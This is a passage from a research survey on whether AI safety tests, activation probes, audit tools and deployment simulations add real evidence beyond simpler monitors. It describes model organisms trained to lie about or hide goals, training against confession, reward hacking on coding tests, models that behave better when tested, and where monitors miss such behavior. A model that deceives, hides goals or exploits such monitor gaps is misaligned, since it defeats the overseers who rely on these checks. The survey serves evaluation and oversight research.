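In the rare-event example, the second signal lost none of the 90 real cases. Even if those cases are representative, the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Safety tests that find no failures have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result should change a lab's beliefs.

The calculation compares two hypotheses: either the model has an elevated rate of harmful responses, or it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur sets at half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

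likelihood ratio = ((1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

Here n is the number of independent trials. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 means the test provides almost no evidence about the risk. The next table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, starting from a 50% chance that the risk is elevated.

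| Elevated rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of elevated risk afterward | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

Finding no failures in 520 independent prompts is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times. Even a single failure would favor the lower hypothesized rate over 1%. If the elevated rate is instead 0.1%, a model with that rate would pass 59% of the time, so passing is only weak evidence against it. Whichever rates are compared, a lab that finds no failures can report a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts like those in the test.

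The amount of evidence a lab needs, like net benefit, depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. But a high success rate isn't enough, because a team that succeeds equally often against unsafe and acceptable models provides no evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so one failed campaign is about as informative as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A second team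 succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, so five of its failed campaigns provide less evidence than one by the first team.

A lab can measure the success rate on unsafe models by using model organisms, which are known to be unsafe. The success rate on acceptable models is harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable. Both estimates can also be misleading if the new model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

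The formula assumes that trials are independent, but several common practices violate this. Many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. By the clustering correction given earlier, 520 prompts in groups of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio then rises from 0.07 to roughly 0.46, which is much weaker evidence. Similarly, if an attacker sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, they count as one trial because they depend on each other.

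Independence alone doesn't make the test representative. A model could pass every test prompt and fail on most real ones if the two sets have little in common. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary users' messages. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended.

### Adding a test that is nearly always clean

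A lab considering another safety test can ask whether any result would change its decision. Suppose it believes there is a 10% chance that a model's risk is elevated, and would delay release if that chance rose above 20%. The table compares two tests the lab could add, using Kaur's formula and the more discriminating team of attackers.

| Added test | How often it would come back clean | Chance of elevated risk after a clean result | Chance after any failure |
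|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, with an elevated harm rate of 0.01% | 97% | 9.8% | 18% |
| One attack campaign | 82% | 1.2% | 50% |

If the lab records only whether the model passed, the 520 prompts can't affect the release, because either result leaves the risk below 20%. The campaign would delay the release 18% of the time. Its clean results are also informative, but they don't change the decision here because the lab would have released the model anyway.

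The prompts could still be worth running because even one failure can be informative. Kaur distinguishes how often a model causes harm from whether it can cause harm at all. One reproducible set of instructions for building a weapon is strong evidence that it can, and may justify a delay even if the estimated harm rate hardly changes. In that case, the lab should use the test to look for failures and give little weight to finding none.

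Past results can't show whether such a test has incremental validity if almost every model passed. Passing a second test may also add less evidence than that test's own likelihood ratio suggests. If both tests use the same kinds of prompts, a model that passes one will probably pass the other, whether or not it is safe. A lab can estimate how much the second test adds by running both on a varied set of model organisms and acceptable models, then comparing how often the unsafe and acceptable models that passed the first test also pass the second.

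## Whether activation probes add to monitors that read text

Most studies that compare activation probes with text monitors test whether the probe could replace the monitor, either by performing better or by performing as well for less money. Showing incremental validity requires testing whether the two together perform better than the monitor alone. Only a few studies have done this, and their results depend heavily on how good the text monitor was.

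### The quiver of arrows

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested on a large scale whether a new kind of probe adds to ordinary probes, though not whether it adds to a text monitor. The new probes take as input the features, or latents, into which a sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activations. Researchers hope that each latent responds to a single recognizable concept, and one in this study responded to mentions of living rooms. If most latents worked like that, a probe could use the few relevant ones and learn from less data.

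The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For the baseline, they applied five standard methods to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. The new probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

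To measure what the new probes added, they used a procedure they call the quiver of arrows, in which each method is an arrow available to a practitioner:

1. Train all the baseline methods and pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
2. Record that method's AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the new probes to the set, pick again on the validation data, and record the new choice's test AUC.
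4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Choosing the method on validation data stops researchers from trying many new probes and reporting whichever scores best on the test data. Adding new probes to the candidates can lower the test score, because a new probe may score best in validation and then do worse on the test data than the method it replaced.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Results also did not improve on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. The procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data, so for two other conditions the researchers instead compared a sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The sparse autoencoder probe was no better when some training labels were wrong,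 and often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language.

An advantage for sparse autoencoder probes can shrink when ordinary probes also use the whole text. In one comparison, sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% in a sample of 60 datasets when only the sparse autoencoder probes made good use of every token, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes did too.

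Kantamneni and colleagues point out that probing is only a proxy for how useful sparse autoencoders are, and that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a probe only slightly. Further tuning might also make the new probes outperform the baselines, although a fair comparison would tune the baselines just as much. The quiver is also a limited test of incremental validity because it picks one method per dataset and never blends two scores. In the invented example with a judge and two probes, Probe B found fewer bad transcripts than the judge, so the quiver would keep the judge and record no gain, even though blending the two found three more. The result is therefore good evidence that sparse autoencoder probes are not a useful alternative to ordinary ones, but weaker evidence that their scores would add nothing to a combination.

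### Blending a probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran the clearest test of whether a probe adds to a text monitor. They blended a probe's scores with those of a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone. Weighting the two scores equally worked nearly as well as using weights tuned on the test set.

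The probe also added more than a second text classifier did, so the gain probably came from more than averaging out random errors. However, the probe read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku 4.5, while the second text classifier was about a third of the Haiku classifier's size. The probe may have helped because a larger model can extract more from the same text, not because activations contain information that the text lacks. Combining the Haiku classifier with a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would help separate these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues had trained such a classifier to label the probe's training data, but their main comparison does not include it.

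The probe's advantage in computation is easier to establish. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Because the probe needs so little computation, it can score every exchange in a cascade, while the text classifier reads only those the probe flags as suspicious. The system averages the two scores for the flagged exchanges. On the test data, the cascade did better than the text classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation.

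The version they built for production has the same structure. They ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, where it scored conversations without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier designs.

| System | Computation, relative to the oldest system | Share of production traffic refused |
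|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
| One text classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Replacing the small text classifier with a probe, and including the probe's score in the final decision, cut computation by a factor of eight. The system refused about 14 more requests per 100,000 than the cascade without probes, but the two systems guarded different models, so the probe may not be the cause. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A lab copying this design should check that combining the scores removes those false alarms.

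### When a cascade improves accuracy

A cascade can save money without improving decisions, so its accuracy has to be compared with that of the text monitor reading everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, makes this comparison on requests for help with cyberattacks. When tested as replacements for the text monitor, the best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

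In the cascade, the probe classifies a request alone when its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error rate than Flash alone. The two systems give the same answer whenever the cascade uses Flash, so the probe must have had a lower error rate on the requests it classified alone than Flash would have had on them.

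This is evidence of added accuracy, but the researchers warn that the error bars are wide. The probe was also trained on labeled examples, while Flash had only a prompt. The researchers tried eight other prompts without significant improvement, but a fine-tuned text classifier would be a fairer baseline.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared probes with text monitors, including fine-tuned classifiers. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, their average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used about a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor detected 55%.

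The study then combined the probe with each text monitor. The probe scored every conversation, the text monitor scored those with probe scores near the middle, and the system averaged the two scores for those conversations. The combination had a higher AUC than either method alone for nearly every text monitor, including Gemma 3 1B, which was worse than the probe. The exception was the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the probe to that monitor reduced the compute needed to reach a given AUC but did not raise the best AUC it could reach.

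That exception matters because Llama 3.3 70B was also the model whose activations the probe read. The probe improved on smaller models reading the text, but not on the same model reading it. One would expect this if the probe mainly contributes a large model's understanding for little compute, which could also explain Anthropic's result. However, this is only one comparison, and the study reports AUC for the cascades, not detections at a 1% false positive rate, where a gain could be larger.

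The choice of outcome also favored the text monitors. GPT-4o labeled conversations as high-stakes or not by reading them, so the text contained everything needed to reproduce its labels. A probe has more opportunity to add predictive value when the outcome depends on what the monitored model will do next.

### Scoring text and activations together

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, ran the most direct tests of addition, and three of the four outcomes concern future behavior. For each outcome, Gao built one monitor from text and other visible information, one from activations, and one from both. The outcomes were:

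- whether a conversation was high-stakes, using data from the study just described;
- whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request, predicted before it began to answer;
- whether an agent in the AgentDojo benchmark would follow an instruction planted in a tool's output;
- whether a web-browsing agent in ST-WebAgentBench would fail its task.

Gao set each threshold on separate data so that, with 95% confidence, the monitor would flag at most 5% of harmless cases. The last column gives the change from adding activations to text, with a 95% interval.

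| Outcome | AUC: text | AUC: activations | AUC: both | Caught: text | Caught: both | Change in cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% | +26 points (15 to 43) |
| Refusal | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% | +11 points (8 to 14) |
| AgentDojo | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% | −3 points (−8 to 0) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 | – | – | – |

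The largest gain, on high-stakes conversations, is the least impressive because the text monitor used only the words in them, and a good judge model would have been harder to improve on. The gain also shrank to 8 points, with an interval that includes zero, when Gao allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless cases.

The refusal result is stronger. The text monitor included forecasts from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the Llama model being monitored, so a larger model's better reading of the text can't explain the gain. More plausibly, the activations helped because they came from the model that was about to respond, while Qwen was predicting another model's response. Some test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points (5 to 12) on the 762 that had not.

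For refusals, though, the activation probe alone also caught 72%. The text monitor added nothing at that threshold, so a lab with this result could switch it off.

Gao did not establish a gain from adding activations on either agent benchmark. The AgentDojo test had only 38 cases with misbehavior, and no monitor caught more than two of them at the 5% limit, so the small drop in the table means little. Cross-validation on the training data is more informative. Adding activations changed the AUC there by −0.014 (interval −0.034 to 0.004), which makes a large gain unlikely. On ST-WebAgentBench the AUC rose by 0.021, but the interval included zero (−0.010 to 0.057). Gao could not compare detection rates on that benchmark because setting the threshold required at least 59 independent harmless cases and only 23 were available.

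Combining signals can also make a monitor's probabilities less accurate. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict when language models would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, using 135 families of related questions. Classifiers that read the text had AUCs from 0.60 to 0.65. A combination of nine other features from a single run of the model reached 0.70, and a probe reached 0.75. Combining the activations with other features gave the highest AUC but the worst calibration. Its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. A lab that acts whenever the predicted risk exceeds 2% would have to recalibrate such a monitor on new data before using it.

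### Studies that tested only replacement

Research on lie detection has mostly compared probes with other methods as rivals. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested several detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. One of them waits until a model has made a statement, then asks it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A classifier looks at how much probability the model gives to "yes" and "no" each time and predicts whether the earlier statement was a lie. When the researchers trained the classifier on activations in place of these answer probabilities, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared.)

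Models calculate their answer probabilities from their activations, so the activations probably contained the information the classifier needed. The drop may have occurred because it is harder to train a classifier on thousands of numbers than on 50. More detailed access therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector. The researchers used activations instead of the answer probabilities, not alongside them, so the result doesn't show whether activations would add anything to those probabilities.

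Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 model organisms to hide something and lie about it. The answer-probability detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50 on these models, no better than chance, and two activation probes had 0.52 and 0.65. A judge model that could read the organisms' reasoning reached 0.82. That comparison favors the judge, because the researchers kept only the lies for which the reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. Both probes had an AUC of 0.75, so part of their poor accuracy came from thresholds that no longer suited the organisms.

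*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) was more favorable to probes. The researchers had small models argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions, and found that probes could compete with GPT-4o at judging which arguments were deceptive. They did not test probes and GPT-4o in combination, and a model instructed to argue for a wrong answer may not resemble one that deceives without being told to.

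Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research group, made the strongest case for replacing text monitors with probes. Their best probe had an AUC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. On BashArena, another set of simulated agent tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Their main results don't include a combined score for a probe and a text monitor, so they don't show whether either one adds predictive value to the other.

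Scoring a probe and a monitor together could change whether a lab should run both. Suppose that, at some threshold, the monitor catches 60 of 100 bad steps and the probe catches 85. If the probe's 85 include all of the monitor's 60, the monitor is redundant. If their misses are unrelated, the probe would catch about 34 of the 40 steps the monitor missed, for a combined total of about 94. Flagging a step when either one fires would also raise more false alarms, so a fair test would use stricter thresholds for the combination. Hollinsworth and colleagues could run this test without collecting new data, because their probes and monitors scored the same steps on SHADE-Arena.

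The text monitors also lacked access to the agent's reasoning and its system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become less reliable as evidence in future models. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open models because their providers blocked some of the requests. A developer monitoring its own agents would not face these restrictions, so the probes might add less to its monitor than these comparisons suggest.

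### Cost, accuracy and new information

The strongest evidence is that probes cost less than text monitors. A developer who already runs the model can get its activations at almost no extra cost, and several independent groups found that probes performed nearly as well as text monitors for a tiny fraction of the price. An outside auditor who has to run the model just to get its activations would save much less. The saving for a whole system is also smaller than for the probe alone, because most designs still send some traffic to a text monitor. Lower cost is not incremental validity, but a lab can spend the savings on monitoring traffic it previously ignored or on running a stronger model on the suspicious cases.

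Several tests suggest that adding a probe to a text monitor improves accuracy, but mainly when the text monitor is small, relies on a prompt alone, or reads only individual words. The refusal result is an exception, but it involves only one small model. Before concluding that a probe makes its monitoring more accurate, a lab should test the probe in combination with the strongest text monitor its budget allows.

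Neither result shows that activations contain information that is unavailable elsewhere. Gao gives a short argument for why an accuracy gain can't establish this. A fixed model calculates its activations from its input, so the same input always produces the same activations. Anyone who had the complete input and unlimited ability to learn could reproduce whatever a probe does. In the notation of information theory,

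I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is the outcome, A is the activations and O is everything the model has read. The equation means that once O is known, A provides no further information about Y. Real monitors have limited ability, which is why probes can still help them.

The argument assumes that the monitor sees everything the model saw and that the model stays the same, but these assumptions often fail in practice. If the monitor can't read the system prompt or the reasoning, activations may reveal something about them. The model can also differ between cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could separate the true and false denials described earlier because the two organisms had different weights, which produced different activations.

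Their broader tests on hidden goals show how much this kind of access might help. For eight organisms, they compared false denials of a goal the organism had with true denials of goals it did not have. The probes' AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five organisms, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. A text monitor shown only the denials would have no sound basis for distinguishing the false ones from the true ones.

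However, the organism's reasoning did contain the information. To make sure of their labels, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a false denial only if a monitor that read this reasoning had flagged it, and a true denial only if the monitor had not. A lab that could read the reasoning would therefore not have needed the probe in these cases. The probes would be more valuable for a model that kept its goal out of its reasoning too, but this selection excluded such cases.

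A simpler baseline, self-report, also did as well as the probe across the eight organisms, with a median AUC of 91.3% compared with the probe's 90.8%. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This score can detect a lie even when the organism's most likely answer is another denial. On the simulated agent tasks, however, the best probe caught more bad steps than self-report at a 1% false positive rate.

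Anyone who can read a model's activations can also read its answer probabilities, so the baseline should include self-report whenever a probe is meant to show what a model is hiding. The remaining test is to combine the probe and self-report scores on lies that the model's written reasoning does not reveal.

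## Whether extra tools improve an auditor's findings

In the studies of probes, a formula combined the scores, and researchers could choose weights that suited the data. In an audit, by contrast, a person or an AI agent usually looks at the available information and decides what, if anything, is wrong with the model. An accurate tool can fail to improve the auditor's judgment, or even make it worse.

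### Human judges given more information

In Schwartz and Wiedel's 1981 study, described earlier, hospital residents made more accurate diagnoses when they had a patient's MMPI results. Because the results came with a computer-generated interpretation, the study doesn't show whether the residents could have used the raw scores. According to Hunsley and Meyer, the researchers checked the residents' suggestions against the diagnoses in the patients' charts. If the clinicians who wrote those charts had also seen the MMPI results, the comparison would have been biased in favor of the MMPI.

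*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) found that extra information can make predictions worse. In the study, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, then learned that student's earlier grade average and that it was the best statistical predictor available. They then predicted the student's grade average for one semester. Afterward, 68 of them made the same kind of prediction for a student they had not interviewed.

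| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 |
| Participant with earlier grades and background | 0.61 |
| Participant with earlier grades, background and an interview | 0.31 |

Some interviewees secretly answered the second half of the questions almost at random, using a rule based on the letters in each question. Their interviewers predicted no worse than the other interviewers and found the interview just as useful. Dana and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good information.

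The evidence that interviews made predictions worse is weaker than the table suggests. The study had only seven grade averages to predict, from five interviewees. With seven independent cases, a correlation of 0.65 or stronger would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The prediction without an interview also always came second, so practice may have improved it. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight other students. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with actual grades when they had watched an interview and 0.26 when they had not. Pooling the two studies still gave a significant disadvantage for interviews, but the conclusion that interviews did not help is better supported.

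Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe the effect of an AI's advice on a person's decisions as the difference between two quantities:

effect of advice = value of the new information − loss from using it badly

The first quantity, the incremental value of the advice to someone who uses it perfectly, can't be negative because that person could ignore the advice. The second quantity can be large when the advice repeats what the person already knows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, then reads a transcript that is four times as likely if the model has one as if it doesn't. The chance rises to 31%. A judge model then flags the same transcript for the same reason. If the auditor treats the flag as independent and equally strong evidence, the estimate rises to 64%, although the flag adds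 no new information. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their theory, when the AI's information overlaps enough with the person's, letting one of them decide alone is always better.

Trials of language models as medical aids have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial of 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that people using a language model were less likely than a control group to identify a relevant condition. But in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, the top diagnosis was correct 77.5%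 of the time with a model and 32.4% without. The students may have gained more than the physicians because they knew less to begin with, so more of the model's advice was new to them.

### What AuditBench tested

*AuditBench* makes the same comparison for an AI auditor, testing it with and without extra information. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, training on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to admit to the behavior, which gave 56 models in total.

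The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and change the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it listed up to ten guesses, and the run succeeded if a judge model classified at least one as describing the planted behavior. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 per target model.

| Extra tool | What it provides | Success rate | Change from chat alone |
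|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% | – |
| Scaffolded text completion | The model's continuations of many text fragments written by a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Petri summaries | Descriptions of 50 conversations from an automated Petri audit | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Honesty steering | Replies produced while pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

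These averages describe the 56 models well, but 14 behaviors are a small sample for generalizing to other hidden behaviors. If a tool's effect varied between behaviors with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 14 behaviors would have a standard error of about 7 points. In that case, chance could easily explain the deficit for Petri but almost certainly not the gain from text completion.

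The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On the latter models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

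White-box tools, which use a model's internal activations, helped mainly on the easier models. One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. Features from a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, raised it to 14. But scaffolded text completion reached 15 without using activations, so an auditor who already had it would gain little here from the other two tools. No white-box tool helped with the models that praised Anthropic researchers. The agent did much better with a tool that made these models write users' messages, because they invented users who worked at Anthropic.

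The training against confession targeted what the models said in conversation, which might have given white-box tools an advantage. One commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement therefore took the results as meaningful evidence against this use of interpretability. Another replied that the results count more against the current tools than against white-box methods in general.

Some of the test models may also be flawed. The researchers found an error in the data for the stronger method, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments, so the figures above replace those they first announced. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original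 model. Tools can't find a behavior that a model barely has. The main results use the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviors more than the original model did, though some may still show them only weakly.

### The tool-to-agent gap

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent. They ran the tool on every model and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knew the planted behavior, whether each output was strong evidence of that behavior. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap, and the researchers found three causes for it.

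The agent underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had plain text completion, it never used the tool. For behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. The scaffolded version helps by having another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, so the agent doesn't have to think of trying many prompts or persist in writing them.

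Tools can also distract the agent. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the planted behaviors. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern opportunities for sabotage, so they suited this benchmark poorly. Honesty steering often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agent then pursued.

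The agent sometimes saw relevant evidence without working out what it meant. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent misread it as sycophancy.

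The third cause may mean that part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured it, because clues can look obvious to a judge who already knows the answer. The researchers also ran a harder test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only a tool's outputs and made ten guesses at the behavior. They still used the informed judge because a tool can reveal relevant evidence that isn't enough to identify the behavior. A tool that passes the judge's test but fails the guessing test may be providing clues that make sense only in hindsight.

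A tool that states a conclusion in plain language may avoid this problem. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes altered versions of a model describe what their training taught them. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool that used activations. Those comparisons predate the repeated experiments, in which scaffolded text completion alone reached 58.0%, so the add-on's lead is uncertain.

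### What a lower average can hide

The agent with Petri summaries found some behaviors that Petri had revealed but missed others that the agent usually found by chatting. A tool like this can lower the average and still help a lab that audits each model more than once. In the invented example below, the tool reduces the chance of finding behavior X but makes it possible to find behavior Y. The calculation assumes that runs are independent.

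| Audits run | Chance of finding X | Chance of finding Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with chat alone | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| One with the tool | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Two with chat alone | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| One of each | 88% | 30% | 59% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because a second audit raises the chance of success even without a new tool. Researchers could make this comparison for Petri and every other AuditBench tool using the published success rates for each model, without running more audits.

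*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) similarly pooled the findings of five AI models that audited benchmarks for errors. Access to summaries of how agents had attempted the tasks had mixed effects on individual auditors. Together, the five found 83.3% of known errors without the summaries and 87.5% with them, a difference of one error.

A fixed token budget also affects the result, because every summary the agent reads leaves fewer tokens for questioning the model. A lab with the same budget would have the same disadvantage, but with a larger budget the agent could read the summaries and still ask as many questions as it would without them.

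A stronger agent might use the tools better, since two of the three causes are failures of skill and the third, distraction, is partly one. But it would probably also find more by chatting alone, which would leave less for the tools to add. AuditBench's main results come from one small agent model, so we can't tell from them which effect would be larger.

### Separating an uninformative tool from a badly used one

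A tool may change an audit's results for reasons other than its content. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor transcripts of the target model's past behavior on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. They tested for reward hacking, where a model uses unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. For one pair of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. The abstract alone produced most of the increase, and the increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently.

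A follow-up to AuditBench would first need to establish whether a tool can add to what the agent already finds. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure this. It fits one predictor of the outcome to the agent's decisions alone and another to the decisions and the signal together, then compares how well someone acting on each would do. For AuditBench, the outcome could be whether a model has a particular behavior. Asking this about all 14 behaviors for all 56 models gives 784 yes-or-no questions, of which 56 have the answer yes. The inputs would be the agent's confidence after chatting with the model and a rating of the tool's evidence by a judge who doesn't know the answer. Researchers should test the predictors on behaviors not used to fit them.

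The next step is to run the agent under four conditions:

1. Chat alone.
2. Chat and the real tool.
3. Chat and a dummy tool, whose outputs have the same format and length but come from an unrelated model.
4. Chat and a short list of leads, which a helper model has prepared from the tool's full output without knowing the answer.

Repeating all four with a larger budget and with a stronger agent would help explain any failure.

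| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The tool's evidence doesn't improve the yes-or-no predictions | The tool adds little information to chat |
| The evidence improves the predictions, but the real tool helps the agent no more than the dummy | The agent isn't using the information |
| The dummy tool does worse than chat alone | Having a tool distracts the agent or uses up its budget |
| Prepared leads help more than the real tool | The agent uses the tool too little or misreads its output |
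| The real tool helps only with a larger budget | Using the tool had displaced useful questions |
| The real tool helps only the stronger agent | The weaker agent lacked the skill to use it |

Testing one tool under four conditions, with two budgets and two agents, requires 16 combinations. At 16 runs per model for each combination, that would be 14,336 runs, compared with 11,648 for AuditBench's 13 conditions. Four runs per model would reduce the total to 3,584, and researchers could plant more behaviors instead. Adding behaviors would do more than repeating runs to show whether the results hold beyond the original 14.

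## Whether simulated deployment forecasts misbehavior better than simple baselines

An audit can show that a model has a bad behavior without showing how often users will encounter it. Before a release, a lab wants to know that rate and whether it will be higher than the rate for the model being replaced. Deployment simulation forecasts these rates. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared its forecasts with real traffic and with two simpler forecasts, so their study comes closer than most AI safety research to a proper test of incremental validity.

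### How deployment simulation works

The method replays old conversations with the new model:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything after them.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for each kind and have a grader model apply them. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
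5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2. The first 11 categories are content that OpenAI disallows, and the other nine are forms of misalignment. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

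| Category | Last release's rate | Simulation's forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
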